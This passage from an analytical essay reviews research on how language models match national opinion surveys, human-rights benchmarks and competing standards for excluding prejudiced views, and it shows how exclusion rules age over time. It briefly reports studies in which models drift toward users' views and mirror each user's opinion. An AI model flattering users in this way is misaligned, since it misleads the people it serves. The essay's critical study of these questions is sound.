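| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to produce answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. BLOOM and Llama-3, for example, produced answers agreeing that a man who cannot father children is "not a real man". Among survey respondents, agreement was most common in Zimbabwe and least common in Japan.

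The 2% to 4% range appears to be the gap between these models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, which is 2.1 percentage points for Qwen and 3.7 for BLOOM. Their gaps with GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, are only 0.1 and 1.7 points. Under the ASEAN declaration, both BLOOM and Qwen had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, but the evidence that less Western models have more is much weaker.

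### Problems with the comparison

All five models are now old. Besides culture, they differ in data, size and safety training, any of which could affect how often a model agrees with a sexist statement. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether moving a single model closer to a country's culture changed its answers.

Their prompt also named no country and had the model complete the sentence "my answer would be", so the experiment measured the opinions a model gives by default. A model with Western defaults might still reproduce Kenyan opinion accurately if asked, which is what distributional pluralism requires. The model also had to pick an option, whereas in conversation it could have explained both sides or declined to answer.

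The judging adds further error. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 answers by hand, and the model judges agreed with the final human labels in 91 per cent of cases. Even a judge that never found a violation would be right 86 per cent of the time if about 14 per cent of answers are violations. The 9 per cent error rate is also larger than the differences between the models. The two researchers disagreed on 12 per cent of the sample, partly over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference.

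Some of the violations are descriptions rather than opinions. When a survey question asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although it describes an abuse without approving of it.

### Which countries models match best

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested newer models on 144 World Values Survey questions and compared the results with survey answers from 66 countries and territories. They asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Their score, based on the Wasserstein distance, is 1 for a perfect match.

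GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its model scored only 0.817 for China. Like Zhou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not name a country in this first test, so the ranking again describes the model's defaults.

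A high score can be misleading if a country's opinions are close to the world average. DeepSeek-R1 scored well on Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the average of human answers matched those countries better than the model did. A score averaged over 144 questions also doesn't show whether a model reproduces a country's views on women or gay people, because the model could do badly on those questions and well on ones about trust and politics.

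Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models to rate, from 1 to 10, how important God is in the lives of people of a given country, sex, age group and level of education. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and the survey answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which wave 7 of the survey did not cover.

| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
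|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

None of the models matched its home population best, and Qwen3 matched China worst. More than half of Chinese respondents chose 1, but Qwen3 mostly answered 7 or 8 when asked to answer for them. The figure for Gemma 3 and China needs checking, because Czolgowski and Iyasele describe the model as answering 7 for almost every group. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, so constant answers of 7 would produce a distance of at least 0.47.

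### Whether training on national answers brings in prejudice

A model trained on a country's answers about homosexuality will give those answers if the training works. Training on the country's answers about other subjects may have the same effect, though this is less obvious. Even if a developer deleted every question about gay people from the training data, the model might become more hostile to them because it had learned to answer like people who tend to be hostile.

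Czolgowski and Iyasele's fine-tuning experiment shows that a model's opinions can shift on a subject missing from the fine-tuning data. Bielik moved closer to five American groups on the importance of God after training on their answers to 236 other questions, none of them about religion. But the model probably learned little about Americans in particular, and seems to have learned to choose higher numbers for everyone. Its answers for Chinese people also rose, and their average distance from the survey results grew by 50 per cent.

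The same method failed with Qwen3. After it was trained on the non-religious answers of five Chinese groups, its answers about God moved 14 to 24 per cent further from the survey results for four of them. One possible reason is that the training data contained only each group's most common answer, which trains a model to answer as if a group split 55 to 45 were unanimous. Qwen3 is also much smaller than Bielik.

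The experiment measured only the question about God, so it can't show whether national training changes answers on gender, sexuality or outsiders. Cao and colleagues trained models on national World Values Survey answers, but the average distances they reported don't show how answers on those topics changed either. A researcher could train a model on Nigerian answers about the economy and politics, then compare its answers about homosexual neighbours before and after. If they became more hostile than those of a model trained on Swedish answers, the training on economics and politics would also have made the model more prejudiced.

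### When models accept limits on rights

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models responded in their own words, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

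Models accepted restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the right to education, more readily than restrictions on political and civil rights. They were also more accepting of restrictions imposed after a natural disaster than of those imposed during civil unrest. They tended to accept restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

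Samway and colleagues did not compare the responses with surveys of people who speak each language, so it is unclear whether the models were reflecting the opinions of Hindi speakers. Safety training that works less well outside English could produce the same pattern. Poor translation could too, although they found that the meaning mostly survived translation back into English.

Instructions had an even larger effect. By default, Google's Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest average, at 2.3. When prompted to be a staunch defender of government authority, it scored close to 5. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 with the same instruction. A low default score therefore doesn't show how a model will behave when a user asks it to adopt an authoritarian view, which steerable pluralism requires it to do.

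Samway and colleagues always described the people affected as "people", without naming a group, whereas Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models 23 questions about each of 205 national and stateless groups, including whether its members should have the right to own property. They counted an answer as hedging if it brought in an opposing view without firmly rejecting it.

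Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 29 per cent of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 11 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 for 2 per cent. No model hedged about slavery or torture, and the models hedged most about the right to take part in elections. Four of the seven models showed statistically significant differences in hedging between groups. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged for about 59 groups, than for Claude Sonnet 4, which hedged for about five, because the statistical test is unreliable with so few cases.

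Models hedged more when a question included the phrase "given their history". Cautious answers can therefore leave some groups with weaker support for their rights than others, even if each answer looks harmless on its own. Javed and colleagues didn't include groups defined by sex or sexual orientation, so their results don't show whether models hedge more about gay people than about Kurds.

The largest of these tests has 1,124 questions and comes from *UDHRBench*, by Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026). They judged 42 per cent of Grok 4.1's answers contrary to the Universal Declaration, 36 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 11 per cent of ChatGPT 5.1's and 10 per cent of those from Fanar 2, a model developed in Qatar. Another 12.5 per cent of Fanar's answers could not be scored, often because a filter had blocked them. Leaving these out raises Fanar's share of contrary answers to about 12 per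 cent.

Fanar had a low rate of human rights violations and two American models did far worse, which doesn't fit the idea that non-Western models violate human rights more often. But Raad and colleagues didn't measure how closely Fanar matches opinion in Qatar, so it may simply be a cautious model whose answers bear little resemblance to what people there think.

The researchers also designed the questions to stress-test the models, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. Two of the researchers wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and some labels are disputable. For example, they failed a model for agreeing that police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily based on crime statistics, a policy that many defenders of human rights would accept with safeguards.

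When Raad and colleagues used models as judges, the choice of judge mattered most in borderline cases. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's model classified 62 per cent of the borderline answers as contrary to human rights, while Fanar's classified 91 per cent as compatible. Zhou and colleagues' violation rates might therefore have been quite different with another panel of judges.

### Three reasons for a mismatch

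Suppose a model meant to match country D answers "never" 5 per cent of the time instead of 60. Its training data may have contained too little text from D to reflect opinion there. The data may have been sufficient, but safety training may have taught the model not to give that answer. Or the researcher may have worded the question in a way that doesn't draw out an answer the model can give. A developer needs to know which, because more data would fix the first problem but not the second, and the third requires neither more data nor more training.

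| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Show the model real answer shares from D on other questions | The gap shrinks |
| Safety training | Compare copies of the model with and without it | Only the copy with safety training avoids "never" |
| Method of asking | Change the language, wording or answer format | The gap shrinks although the model is the same |

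Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a good part of the mismatch with China comes from how the model was asked. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.817 to 0.850 when they asked in Chinese instead of English, and to 0.883 when they also told it to answer as someone from China. Adding five examples of how Chinese respondents' answers were actually distributed raised it only slightly, to 0.898. The model evidently contained more information about Chinese opinion than its default answers reflected.

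However, their method can't detect every effect of safety training, because they asked models to state percentages. A model may report that 60 per cent of people condemn homosexuality but refuse to condemn it when answering as one of those people. If a model states the right percentages but its sampled answers don't match them, the cause could be safety training or the method of asking, but not missing data.

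Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute Qwen3's answers about God to training on human feedback, suggesting that raters preferred respectful answers about religion. They didn't test the model before that training, so the answers could instead reflect a lack of knowledge. Sorensen and colleagues compared Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning and found that its answers became less similar to those of survey respondents. But fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to be safe, and the average distance they report doesn't show whether prejudiced answers fell more than others.

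A sharper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same instructions, leaving the safety examples out of one, and then ask both to answer as Nigerians on homosexuality and on a harmless subject that Nigerians also largely agree about. If both copies did badly on both subjects, the model would probably lack data on Nigeria. If only the copy with safety training did badly, and only on homosexuality, the safety training would probably have taught it to exclude an opinion that the developer had no written rule against.

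## Whose standard should set the boundary

Safety training can make a model avoid an opinion that nobody decided to exclude. A developer who writes an explicit rule has to decide whose judgement the rule should follow. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable as candidates. It treats human preferences as evidence for how a model should behave, not as the final standard, so someone still has to weigh that evidence.

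### Two test cases

In country D, as before, 60 per cent of adults say homosexuality is "never" justifiable, 30 per cent "sometimes" and 10 per cent "always". Suppose D's law permits all three answers, but most people there would bar "always". In another invented country, L, the shares are 40, 20 and 40 per cent, and no majority wants to bar any answer, but a law like Russia's forbids speaking well of homosexuality, which makes "always" illegal. Suppose also that most gay people in both countries would bar "never".

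The table shows what a developer would remove under seven standards, with the share of the population's answers in brackets.

| Standard | Rule | Removed in D | Removed in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| National majority | Remove what most people would bar | "Always" (10%) | Nothing |
| National law | Remove what the law forbids | Nothing | "Always" (40%) |
| International human rights law | Remove incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence | Nothing | Nothing |
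| Target group | Remove what most gay people would bar | "Never" (60%) | "Never" (40%) |
| Deliberating public | Remove what all the main camps agree to remove | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer | Remove what company policy excludes | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| Floor tied to outside benchmarks | Remove what is false, dishonest or unlawful | Nothing | "Always" (40%) |

Of the standards that give a definite result, only the target group's standard removes the answer that condemns homosexuality. In L, a developer whose standard keeps the answer "always" must also choose between breaking the law, withholding it anyway and leaving the country.

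### The national majority and the national law

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives several arguments for letting people vote on a model's principles. Voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It can also make a rule legitimate, because people have agreed to it. A foreign company that follows D's majority can also say that it isn't telling people in D what to think.

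But the people whom a prejudice harms are usually a minority, so they lose the vote, as gay people do in D. A defender of majority rule can reply that democracies limit majorities through constitutional rights, which voters generally accept. In that case the rights, rather than the vote, protect gay people in D, and the developer needs a standard for choosing those rights.

National law has the advantage of being public, reviewable by courts, and already binding on the company. Gabriel notes that societies already judge algorithms by their own principles of justice. In the United States, for example, critics have objected that software used in parole decisions departs from the fairness the justice system promises.

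He gives three reasons for looking beyond national principles. First, unless one accepts "a naive form of cultural relativism", controlling a territory can't by itself give someone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, separate national standards would do nothing to prevent conflicts between groups with different moral views. Third, AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country. This last reason is weak for chatbots, since companies can already filter answers by location.

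L illustrates the first reason, because its government would remove an answer that two in five people give, even though no majority wants it barred. A developer can say she is complying with L's law without endorsing it. That may justify what she does in L, but it doesn't help her in D, where the law permits every answer.

### Human rights and their critics

Gabriel would rather find principles that people with different beliefs can all accept for their own reasons, a kind of agreement the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". He considers human rights a promising candidate. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see these rights as a contract between citizen and state or as a proven way to reduce harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If the consensus is real, a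 developer can follow it without imposing one group's values on another.

Human rights law is fairly clear about governments. L's ban would probably violate the right to free expression, and "never justifiable" is too mild to count as incitement. But the law deals mainly with what states owe individuals, and Gabriel acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply it to an AI system. A developer will keep "never justifiable" if she asks which answers the law lets people give, but she may well remove it if she asks which answers treat gay people as equals.

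A relativist would say there is no position outside all societies from which to judge D, and that apparent agreement on rights is only agreement on words. Gabriel reports some evidence for the second claim. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Similarly, governments can all endorse equality while disagreeing about whether it covers gay people.

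The relativist has a harder time saying what D's own standard is, because four in ten adults there don't say "never". A developer who defers to "D's values" is therefore taking the majority's side in a domestic dispute.

Postcolonial critics are concerned with who has the power to set the standard. Gabriel warns that building a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology could lead to domination, and cites scholars who worry that this is already happening. Companies wrote the largest share of the 84 documents. Most came from rich countries, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. If an American company removes the answer that 60 per cent of people in D give, outsiders are again deciding which local opinions count.

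This is a good objection to how companies and governments have written the standards so far, and Gabriel himself concludes that talk of a consensus on AI may be premature. But the objection doesn't show that protecting minorities is a purely Western idea. Gabriel mentions ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethic which holds that "a person is a person through other persons". Someone in D could draw on ubuntu to condemn contempt for gay people without borrowing from Europe, although others in D might interpret it differently.

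Gabriel also discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be gay in D would not want a chatbot to condemn him in six answers out of ten. But he might also belong to a church that teaches this view, in which case he would not want the chatbot to hide that the view exists. A model that reports the view without expressing it would largely satisfy both concerns.

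### The people a prejudice targets

Members of a targeted group bear the harm and often recognise it when others miss it, as the Australian raters did with a slur for Aboriginal people. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) advise developers to consider people who never use a model but may still be harmed by it, especially those with little say in its design. One example is a gay man in D whose neighbours ask a chatbot about homosexuality.

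However, a group's members may disagree, and several groups can claim protection from answers to the same question. Religious conservatives in D might say that "always justifiable" insults their faith. If they and gay people could each veto answers, only "sometimes" would remain. One reply is that "always" rejects a belief without attacking the people who hold it. The same distinction is an argument against blasphemy laws. But many conservatives would say that "never" condemns conduct, not people, so someone outside both groups would have to judge whether each answer attacks people.

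A developer could give the targets more weight without giving them a veto. Ratto and colleagues propose weighting contributions by factors such as expertise and equity, as well as by how common a view is. If 5 per cent of people in D are gay and each counts 10 times, they have 34 per cent of the total weight. Counting each 20 times would give them a narrow majority. The survey data can't show which weight is right, so whoever picks it largely decides the result. The target group's testimony therefore works better as evidence of harm than as a complete rule.

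### An experiment in public input

Citizens who hear each other's arguments may reach a better judgement than a poll would record, because minorities can explain how an exclusion or an insult would affect them. The organisers of such discussions still have to decide who takes part, which proposals people see and how to count the votes.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) made those decisions in an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. They didn't discuss the proposals directly, so the experiment tested structured voting more than deliberation.

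The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. They then scored each statement s by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The researchers scored statements by group-aware consensus (GAC) and added them, from the highest score down, until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles. The lowest accepted score was about 0.72, which a statement gets if 85 per cent of each group agree with it.

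Suppose D's public also splits into two camps. In the conservative camp, 20 per cent support barring "never", compared with 90 per cent in the liberal camp, which gives a score of 0.18. For barring "always", the figures are 85 and 5 per cent, and the score is 0.04. Neither passes, so the method removes nothing and the model has to rely on vaguer principles that both camps accept, such as being respectful.

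*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this, because a large group can't simply outvote a small one. But it protects only groups whose members vote alike. If gay participants were spread across both camps, they wouldn't control either camp's veto.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories tested, and the two performed about equally on language and mathematics. On OpinionQA, however, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. Many of the public's principles called for impartiality, so following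 them made the model's answers less like the public's own opinions.

The experiment shows little about where people would draw the line around hateful opinions. The researchers removed hateful and offensive statements, along with duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, before participants could vote on them. Although the researchers set the criteria in advance, they, rather than the public, decided what counted as hateful. All the participants were American, and a similar exercise in D or L could produce quite different principles.

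### The developer's own judgement

A company can defend its own standard by arguing that somebody has to make the decision and answer for it. It can publish the rule, apply it consistently and correct mistakes quickly. It also doesn't have to build a machine that insults people, just as a newspaper doesn't have to print every letter it receives.

The usual objection is that a few unelected people with commercial interests would decide for millions which opinions to exclude. According to Ziems and colleagues, project managers and clients often choose the values that data labellers apply, and most users have little influence over a model's design. Publishing the rule lets people criticise it but doesn't let them vote on it.

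A developer can't avoid responsibility by adopting one of the other standards, because choosing D's majority over its gay minority is also the developer's decision. In D and L, a developer with rules like Meta's would keep both the answers "never" and "always", while one that treats "never" as prejudice would remove the most common answer in D.

### A floor tied to outside benchmarks

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should not take people's preferences as the target. They point out that a faithful copy of human opinion would include many views that AI companies publicly disavow. They cite estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe a child's upbringing requires physical punishment. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. They add that hundreds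 of millions or more accept wife-beating in some circumstances, the death penalty for leaving Islam, or caste segregation in housing or marriage.

The figure of two billion appears to include everyone in those countries, so fewer people hold the view. Some of Kazeev and Phan's other evidence concerns practices rather than values. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through personal connections, which doesn't mean they approve. But the numbers are large enough to support the main point that a model matching these populations would often say things its maker rejects.

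Kazeev and Phan propose a floor, a minimum standard that a model must meet whatever the reference population prefers: competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence, meaning that the model solves the user's actual problem, is the goal. The other three limit how the model may pursue it, and the model refuses if no answer respects them all. Above the floor, a model can adapt to local customs and present a range of views on genuine disagreements, such as economic growth against conservation.

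They anticipate the objection that these values are Western. They concede that any defence of the floor comes from within some tradition, but argue that what matters is how each part is judged, and that none of the parts depends on what a population prefers. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by results, honesty against the model's own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

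This works well for accuracy, since a vaccine either prevents a disease or doesn't, whatever people in a country believe. It is a less convincing reason for leaving equality or piety out of the floor, because lacking an outside benchmark doesn't make a value less important. Kazeev and Phan also say that AI researchers have in practice already committed to such benchmarks, but that won't reassure someone who thinks those researchers are too Western.

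The floor also does not reliably exclude prejudice. Kazeev and Phan treat a dispute over values as legitimate if no outside benchmark makes one side right and a model could take either side without violating the floor. They say gender roles have no such benchmark. By this test, the survey statement that men should have more right to a job than women is a legitimate opinion, and so is "never justifiable". Yet they count misogyny as a violation and object specifically to models that reproduce it at the rate found in a population.

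The accuracy requirement closes part of this gap by excluding the false claims that homosexuality is a disorder and that gay people in general are paedophiles. But someone can condemn homosexuality without making any factual claim, and "I hate women" may be an accurate report of the speaker's feelings. To exclude such statements, Kazeev and Phan would need a further principle, such as equal respect for persons, and that principle would lack the kind of benchmark they demand.

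The lawfulness requirement doesn't help where the law itself discriminates. Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness by how predictably and evenly a state applies its rules, not by whether the rules are just. L's ban can pass that test if the police enforce it against everyone who speaks well of homosexuality.

They treat unjust laws separately and distinguish laws that require silence from laws that require falsehood. A developer may comply with a law that requires silence, reading it as narrowly as possible and telling users about the restriction where that is legal. If a law requires a model to assert something false, no lawful answer meets the floor, and the company has to obey or leave the market.

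In L, the model would withhold "always" and explain why, which is more honest than removing it silently. But if it still gave "never" as an answer, users would hear only one side. It would do better to decline the whole question, which Kazeev and Phan allow. Their distinction also gives no clear guidance if L orders chatbots to say that homosexuality is wrong, because no outside benchmark can show that a moral claim is false.

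### How the model's purpose changes the answer

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish whose opinions a model should reflect from what it should do with those opinions. A boundary that suits one use can be wrong for another, even if the reference population is the same.

A charity in D that simulates survey respondents to plan a campaign against homophobia needs prejudiced answers to appear in their true proportion, as does the researcher studying the obstacles female candidates face. The charity isn't asking for advice and knows that the answers aren't the model's own view. Kazeev and Phan's objection to reproducing misogyny in its true proportion goes too far for this use, because reproducing prejudice accurately here does little harm and may help the people it targets.

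The same answers would be harmful if a teenager in D asked a chatbot whether it is wrong to be gay. Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching a population doesn't guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

Agreeing with each user is no solution either. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) note in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model which mirrors every user's view will reproduce the overall distribution of expressed views while challenging nobody. In D, it would tell both the 60 per cent who condemn homosexuality and the 10 per cent who fully accept it that they are right, and it could still pass a test of distributional pluralism.

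Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to admit the limits of any view it expresses, point out when others disagree, and change its position only for good reasons. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, both models tended to shift towards the user's view and did poorly at revising their positions in a principled way. The researchers recognise that any score for how "principled" a revision is reflects somebody's perspective. A model advising the teenager could say that most people in D disapprove and many people elsewhere don't. The developer would still have to decide whether the model should also reassure him.

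The case for keeping prejudiced opinions is weakest when a model speaks in its own voice. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) argues that chatbots have no right to free speech and that people need not tolerate opinions a chatbot purports to have. Users have an interest in learning what others believe, but a factual report of those beliefs can satisfy it.

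Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the right norms depend on the purpose of a conversation. In science, a model should above all be accurate and keep facts separate from opinions. In public political debate, it should be civil, which means communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. They acknowledge that manners vary between societies and that some codes of politeness enforce caste or male authority, so they ask designers to follow the values behind civility instead of local custom. Such a model would neither volunteer "never" nor insult religious conservatives in D or L. A relativist can reject this democratic ideal, but users could still ask the model how many people in D say "never".

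Fiction allows more freedom because a novelist may need a convincing bigot, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think models should often avoid racist and homophobic content there too. They also expect purposes to overlap, as in political satire. A user can falsely claim to be a researcher, and a general chatbot has little way of checking. A developer can reduce this problem by offering simulated respondents only through a separate research service.

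## How fixed exclusion rules age

Whichever standard a developer follows, attitudes keep changing after she writes her rule. Unless she updates it, the rule will go on excluding opinions that have become acceptable and admitting opinions that have become unacceptable.

A rule can also fail because words change meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the Covid-19 pandemic. A word list made before such a change misses the insult, and a list that includes "gammon" may flag a recipe. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) warns that lists fixed in advance produce both kinds of mistake.

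### A back-test

A back-test applies a rule to the past to see how it would have performed. In the first three rows of the table below, the rule keeps a view only if most Americans accepted it at the time. In the fourth row, the test is whether France had a specific ban on Holocaust denial, and in the fifth, it is whether American law let a state punish the speaker. "Error" means the result differs from today's.

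| Opinion | 1958 | 1973 | 1990 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black and white people may marry" | Removed (error) | Removed (error) | Removed (error) | Kept |
| "Same-sex relations are not wrong" | Probably removed (error) | Removed (error) | Removed (error) | Kept |
| "Women are as fit for politics as men" | Probably removed (error) | Probably removed (error) | Unclear | Kept |
| "The Holocaust never happened" | Kept (error) | Kept (error) | Removed | Removed |
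| "Black people are criminals", from a public speaker | Removed in Illinois (error) | Probably kept | Probably kept | Kept |

Some cells use polls from nearby years. The 1990 result for interracial marriage uses Gallup's 1991 figure of 48 per cent approval, so three more points would have reversed it. The row on women uses answers about whether women should stay at home. Someone could believe that women should stay at home and still vote for one, so the row may overstate the errors.

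The 1958 rule gets all five opinions wrong. It removes three views that most Americans now accept, keeps a falsehood that France now bans, and removes racist speech that American law now protects. Under today's German law, however, keeping the speech in the last row could be the error. Whether a rule is outdated therefore depends on the country.

Today's column contains no errors only because the back-test compares today's rule with today's standards. By the standards of 1958, today's rule would get the same five opinions wrong. The back-test therefore depends on the assumption that opinion has improved, which surveys can't establish. A back-test run in 2060 might show errors in today's column too.

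### How the data age

A developer's information is already old when she writes an exclusion rule. In 2026, for example, the answers from wave 7 of the World Values Survey are four to nine years old. A model's training text also stops at a cut-off date, and the model then stays in use for months or years.

If the share of people who accept a view changes by d percentage points a year, the error after t years is

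error = d × t

American opinion on same-sex relations has recently shifted by 1.9 points a year, so survey answers four to nine years old are off by 8 to 17 points. The survey's chance error is only about three points, so the error from ageing exceeds it in less than two years. In Nigeria, where opinion has hardly moved, answers of the same age are off by about one point.

An exclusion rule turns this gradual error into a sudden one. Suppose a rule keeps views that at least half the population accepts, and 42 per cent accept a view today. If acceptance rises by 1.9 percentage points a year, the view crosses the threshold after 4.2 years. Removing it is correct by the rule's own test until then, but wrong afterwards because a majority accepts it.

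Old labels cause a related problem for classifiers. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on labelled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Over that period, most models' scores fell for detecting hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older word associations.

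But the samples also changed. One small model identified no hateful posts in any year, yet its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it labelled every post harmless, the hateful share of the sample must have fallen from about half to 29 per cent. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score on hateful posts to about 0.64, even with the same error rates. Changing language may explain the remaining drop, which is much smaller than the reported one.

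Their second experiment is less open to this objection. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, and six of the 20 models changed their label in more than a tenth of cases. The models' rankings on four standard hate speech tests also did not predict their rankings on the posts from different years. A good score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a filter works now.

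### Trying to predict moral change

A developer could try to anticipate changes in opinion instead of waiting for them. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for methods that follow or predict moral change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on each century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people from nine centuries.

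The researchers describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of the world. The hidden state is what people value. Each step represents a century, and the AI system questions that century's model and infers its values from the answers. A transition rule determines how values change before the next step, and a utility function scores the whole sequence. To compare values, the researchers summarize each model's answers to thousands of moral questions as 19 numbers.

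One task is to follow people's values as they change, and another is to predict them. In a third, called coevolution, the AI system's answers also influence the people, and the score depends on where their values end up.

A "lifelong" algorithm retrains the AI system on current preferences at every step, while an "extrapolative" algorithm trains it on a forecast of future preferences. Suppose people preferred answer B to answer A in one century, recorded as −1, and A to B in the next, recorded as +1. A straight line through those points gives +3 for the following century, so the extrapolative algorithm gives the preference for A three times the usual weight. Another version fits a curve to preferences from three centuries.

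The table shows each approach's best score.

| Task | Maximum | Lifelong | Straight-line forecast | Curved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.75 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolution | 45 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Retraining on current values did best even at prediction. The curved forecast did best only at coevolution, by a margin too small to mean much. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They could run the experiments only on the smaller models, and they found that their historical models reflected past values imperfectly. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English.

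The time step is also far too long for an exclusion rule, since the whole change in American opinion on interracial marriage would fit inside a single step. Although the researchers say they assume no direction of moral progress, the prediction and coevolution scores give extra credit for resembling later centuries. The scoring therefore rests on the assumption that later values are better, which the back-test could not justify.

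### Feedback between models and users

Value lock-in means fixing one period's values in institutions or machines, which makes those values hard to change later. A language model could contribute to this by learning opinions from people, repeating them to millions of users and then learning from what those users write. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this loop narrows how people write and think, because models already tend to reproduce common patterns.

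Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a mathematical account. Each user gathers evidence about an unknown quantity and tells the model what she believes. The model combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. She treats this as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. If n is the number of users, λ₁ the weight the model gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the model's, the group becomes confident in a false answer when

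n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1. The condition looks easy to meet with millions of users, but the researchers note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows. The model leaves out conversations between users, who in reality can correct each other. It also assumes that the question has a true answer, which may not be the case for moral questions.

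They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion and consulted a supposed expert that only summarised the group's views. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one extreme. People may be harder to persuade than copies of one model told to trust an expert.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI models over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward when new model versions arrived, but over the whole period it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers compared the most active users with themselves over time, all six measures showed a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. The measures also track which concepts people mention,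 not what they think of them, so someone who asks about abortion less often may hold the same opinion as before.

Personalised models might weaken the loop. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that personalisation can preserve differences between writers, whereas a shared language model can reduce them to a low level. This result is about language rather than values. Qiu and colleagues expect personalisation only to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

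Exclusion could make lock-in worse by removing minority opinions that might later spread. A model matched to Americans in 1958 would have approved of interracial marriage in one answer out of 25, and a majority rule for exclusion would have removed that answer too. These studies didn't test exclusion rules, so the size of the effect is unknown. People in 1958 could also have heard the argument for interracial marriage from churches, courts and campaigners.

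### The specification trap

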